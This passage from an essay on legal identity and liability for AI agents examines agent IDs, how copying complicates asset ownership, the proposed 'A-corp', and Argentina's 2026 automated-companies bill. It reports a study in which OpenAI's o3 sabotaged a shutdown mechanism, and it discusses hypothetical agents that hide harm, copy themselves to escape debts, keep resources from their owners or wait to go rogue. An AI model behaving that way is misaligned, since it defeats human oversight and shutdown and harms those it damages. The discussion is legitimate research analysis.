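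An agent ID could have shortened the 81 days. If the form had received one and the site's software had checked it, the police could have known in July that an AI agent had sent the tip and that Anthropic was the company to call. The ID would not have helped if it had sat unread with the rest of the spam. A tip line also has good reason to accept anonymous tips from people, so it could not simply refuse every sender without an ID.

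If the ID had linked to Claude's instructions and to the tools the instance could use, it could have preserved some of the evidence on whether Claude exceeded those instructions or Anthropic supervised it carelessly. It would not have settled either question. Links to past incidents might matter even more. If the record showed that earlier instances had submitted forms on real websites, Anthropic would have found it much harder to call the next such incident unforeseeable.

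The case would be different if a customer had set the same task through a small software company's product built on Claude. An ID with identity binding would have led the police to the customer first. Under Kolt's test, the customer might well be the wrong person to pay, because the software company could have blocked form submissions and Anthropic could have trained the model differently. The police would need to find out what each company had known about the risk, and most of that would be in the companies' test results and internal records, which a customer's ID need not include.

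## Whether an identified agent could be a legal entity

Kolt explicitly sets legal personhood aside, and Chan and colleagues describe identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company that the law already recognises. Neither proposes that an agent should own money, sign contracts or be a defendant. Later authors have proposed something close to that, which requires more than tracing does.

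Tracing works even if the boundary between instances is a matter of convention because, as Chan and colleagues observed, ancestor links provide the same information wherever the boundary is drawn. If someone copies instance A to start instance C for another user, C's ID would lead to the same incidents whether C begins at the copy or includes everything A did up to then.

If C includes A's past, C may owe whatever A owed before the copy, but if C begins at the copy, it owes none of those debts. Two agents can't both spend the same hundred dollars, although any number of people can read the same incident record. A legal system that let agents own things would therefore need a rule for who keeps the assets and debts after a branch or a merge, and ancestor links don't provide one.

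### A copied agent with $100,000

Suppose the law let AI agents own money, and a purchasing agent controlled $100,000. Someone copies the agent, including its history, and both versions keep working. One of them mistakenly tells a cold store to switch off its freezers, which ruins $150,000 of a fish wholesaler's stock. How much the wholesaler can recover depends on whom it can sue.

| Defendant | Most the wholesaler can collect |
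|---|---|
| The instance that gave the instruction | $0, $50,000 or $100,000, depending on who owns the account after the copy |
| All instances of the model | $150,000, if together they own that much |
| The whole line of copies | $100,000 |
| A registered entity that owns the account | $100,000, plus anything its owner has to add |

If the defendant is the instance, the law could let the original keep the account, but then an agent could copy itself before any risky job and have the copy, which would have no money, do it. If an answer is regenerated, there may be no original, since both branches continue the same conversation. The law could instead split the account equally, but then an agent could shrink each copy's share by making more copies. With ten copies instead of two, the wholesaler would collect only $10,000.

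The wholesaler would be paid in full if it sued every instance of the model. With a million instances, each would owe 15 cents. But nearly all the money would come from strangers' agents that had nothing to do with the fish, and an agent would have little reason to be careful if its own mistakes cost it only 15 cents.

Treating the whole line of copies as one debtor closes the loophole, since it no longer matters which copy holds the money. But merges make it hard to decide what belongs to the line. If one of the copies had earlier merged with a stranger's agent that owned $80,000, a court would have to decide whether that money belongs to the line too. The wholesaler would also need an unbroken chain of ancestor links to connect the copies.

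With a registered entity, neither copy owns anything. The account belongs to the entity, which pays no matter which copy gave the instruction. The wholesaler is still $50,000 short, and whether it gets the rest depends on the owner's liability.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by two legal scholars and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), contains the most developed proposal for such an entity. It opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection, and Claude creates seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends out a cluster of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI visits the user because one of these agents had routed the user's traffic through a defence contractor's network. The Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the Claude instance that approved the route.

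Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. They expect people to resist it, because anyone who uses agents risks liability and would rather their agents were hard to trace.

Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues cite the ID paper as an approach that could solve thin identity but not thick. This is fair, although IDs also tell apart six sessions belonging to one customer, which thin identity doesn't require. But an ID marks off a session and its history regardless of goals, so seventeen copies working towards one goal would have seventeen IDs.

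Thick identity is needed partly because the person to whom thin identity leads may be abroad, dead or broke. The larger reason is that even a careful and solvent principal cannot foresee or check every decision an agent makes, and nobody fully controls the mixture of training, standing instructions, prompts and memories that shapes an agent's goals. If a Walmart employee murders several people, courts can ask whether Walmart should have prevented the killings, but they also punish the employee, who could have prevented them by not committing them. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to punish AI agents directly as well.

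That only makes sense if agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues claim that they do in a purely behavioural sense, by which they mean that an agent pursuing a goal will change course when one route becomes less favourable, whether or not it feels anything. In their online simulation, language models change their choices as the legal payoffs change. This is some evidence, but responding to a payoff in a simulation is easier than taking account of a lawsuit that may come months after the job is done.

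The penalty also has to reach the right agent. They illustrate this with twins called Anna and Betty, where the right number of defendants depends on what the twins want. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both.

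For AI agents, the answer may differ between models. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies somewhat as they care about themselves. The inference is shaky, because "you will never run again" is a stronger warning than "allow yourself to be shut down" even for a model indifferent to copies.

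### How an A-corp would work

Nobody has a reliable way to look inside a group of AI agents and see which of them share a goal. Arbel and colleagues think the law can do without one, and propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Ordinary Delaware corporations can't be run by AIs, because state law requires their directors to be natural persons.

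Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which works through a private key. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager. Everything the manager does with the key, and nothing done without it, would legally be the A-corp's act. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100 or to view settings without changing them. A public registry would list the owners and the matching public keys, and could also list each token's limits.

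In the freezer case, the cold store's software would check the agent's token against the registry. A token that covered only buying fish would fail the check, and the freezers would stay on. If the token covered the instruction, the A-corp would have to pay and could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. The arrangement would also close the gap that agency law leaves in chains of sub-agents, because every sub-agent that uses the A-corp's credentials acts for an entity with money and an address.

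A copy of an agent has a claim on the $100,000 only if it also has the master key. In that case, the copy and the original can each spend all of the money, and the A-corp is bound by what either does. Tokens can be revoked, but Arbel and colleagues say little about what happens when two agents hold the same master key and disagree.

The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had put into the A-corp. Courts could still make owners pay personally if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harm or negligently built the agent would also be personally liable. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

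### From property to a coherent agent

The claim that A-corps would also provide thick identity rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If agents hold those resources through A-corps, a court that takes an A-corp's money makes the agent's goal harder to reach. The thesis builds on an older argument, usually given as a reason to fear AI, that agents with almost any goal will try to acquire resources.

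The keyholder therefore has a strong reason to be careful about sharing control. Suppose one Claude holds the key and has to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research cars to the airport, and give it more authority later if it proves reliable, but it would be foolish to hand over the whole budget. Broad powers should go only to AIs with the same goals. Others can still do limited work, and the A-corp might pay them by letting them spend a little of its money on their own goals.

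Some keyholders will misjudge this. If two AIs with conflicting goals both gain control, each has a reason to spend the A-corp's money before the other does, and the money soon runs out. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose managers share goals. Arbel and colleagues conclude that incentives and selection together would turn A-corps into coherent agents that respond to liability, without anyone having to decide whether seventeen Claude instances are one agent or seventeen.

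This prediction is about a kind of company that does not exist, and it relies heavily on a comparison with human firms, which don't always become coherent. A profitable company can survive years of feuding managers because its income covers the waste, and a profitable A-corp presumably could too. Selection also removes the A-corps that run out of money, which are not necessarily the ones that do harm, so an A-corp that was good at hiding the damage it caused would survive.

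Even a perfectly coherent A-corp would have too little reason to avoid harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose skipping a safety check saves the A-corp $4,000 but carries a 3 per cent chance of destroying fish worth $150,000. The expected damage is $4,500, so it should do the check. But it has only $100,000 to lose, so its own expected loss is $3,000, and it gains $1,000 on average by skipping the check. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker still for an agent that will complete its goal before anyone sues. For example, the Claude that booked the flight to Istanbul may have no further use for the money once the flight has landed.

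Kolt's warning about agents that value their own money also applies here. The resource constraint thesis doesn't require an agent to want money for its own sake, but an agent that needs money for its goals has much the same reason to keep it from its owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner may take the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. That would remove the resources that were supposed to let the law constrain the agent.

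They also consider that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to go rogue, and that an A-corp could help it gather resources in the meantime. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for it to do so where courts can see and seize them. They add that a steady legal income makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps with an interest in stable trade would help stop one that tried. This seems reasonable for an AI that wants moderate wealth, but it is less reassuring for one whose goals require more than it could ever earn legally.

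### Owners who hide behind the entity

An owner could divide a business among many A-corps, leave little money in each and assign the most dangerous work to those with the least. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an owner could use this strategy with far fewer companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case they cite, a man had divided his taxis among ten companies with two cabs each. After one of the cabs hit a pedestrian, New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts the pedestrian had alleged.

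Courts could be stricter with A-corps, as Arbel and colleagues recommend, or legislators could require minimum capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues give no figure for either, though they accept that the market will not solve the problem alone. A bank can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has no money, but the fish wholesaler never chose to deal with one. Some customers prefer not to know who is behind an agent, and dishonest agents will lie about it.

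They would eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to be registered, and require businesses to check the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that failed to check might share liability for any damage the agent caused. As with identity binding, the owner's name could remain hidden in ordinary transactions. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

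Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, had earlier argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that regulators would have leverage because these businesses would need access to American markets and to computing power. That depends on the big jurisdictions imposing the rules, and the owners of harmful A-corps would have an incentive to look for a jurisdiction that didn't.

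### Responsibility without a new legal person

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that humans should remain responsible for what AI agents do, and that agents should not receive legal personhood however human they seem. They think rogue behaviour is less likely than many legal scholars fear, because an agent must act through other companies' software. A payment service, for example, can refuse a transaction or require the user's confirmation. The companies that build and deploy agents can be made to use such controls, and already have assets and legal duties.

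On this view, the company that used the copied purchasing agent owes the wholesaler $150,000, if the law makes it liable, regardless of how many copies there were. Arbel and colleagues would reply that making the company pay deters nothing if it could not have prevented the mistake. But a company that can't predict an agent's individual decisions can still give it a smaller budget, stop it from buying freezers or buy insurance. Employers already pay for many wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer was not careless. The case for an A-corp is strongest where no such precaution would have helped and the agent itself would have responded to the threat of losing money. It is not yet clear how often both are true.

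The law could also impose duties on agents without letting them own anything. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders from their principals. They argue that an AI agent could have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Copying an agent causes much less trouble for its duties than for a bank account, because a duty not to commit fraud applies to every copy and doesn't have to be divided between them. The duty would not compensate the wholesaler, though, so somebody with money would still have to be liable.

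### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for a new general companies law that would allow companies to operate through autonomous algorithms or AI agents. Diario Judicial (2026) observed that when a business has no human operators, it is hard to decide how to attribute intent and responsibility, and how to prove anything. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

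The bill would register a company, but not the model it uses or the instances that act for it. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that Article 14 requires an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company must also answer with its assets for harm that its AI agents cause. Arbel and colleagues approve of the liability rule but object that the bill creates no registry of keys and does not require disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. The fish wholesaler could sue an automated company if it could find out which company's agent had called the cold store.

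Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That is stricter than the A-corp, whose owners would normally risk only their investment. If the promoter's liability covered the freezer accident, the promoter would owe the missing $50,000.

In August the government decided to tighten the rules further. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, leader of the governing party's Senate bloc, said that a person or legal entity would have to take responsibility for an automated company. Its management would need to include at least one legal entity capable of controlling the automated systems. El Día concluded that this ruled out a company with no human involvement. But a legal entity can be another company, so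 the change might only shift the search for a responsible human to that company.

ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that the proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts warned that it could turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes the identification of their real owners.
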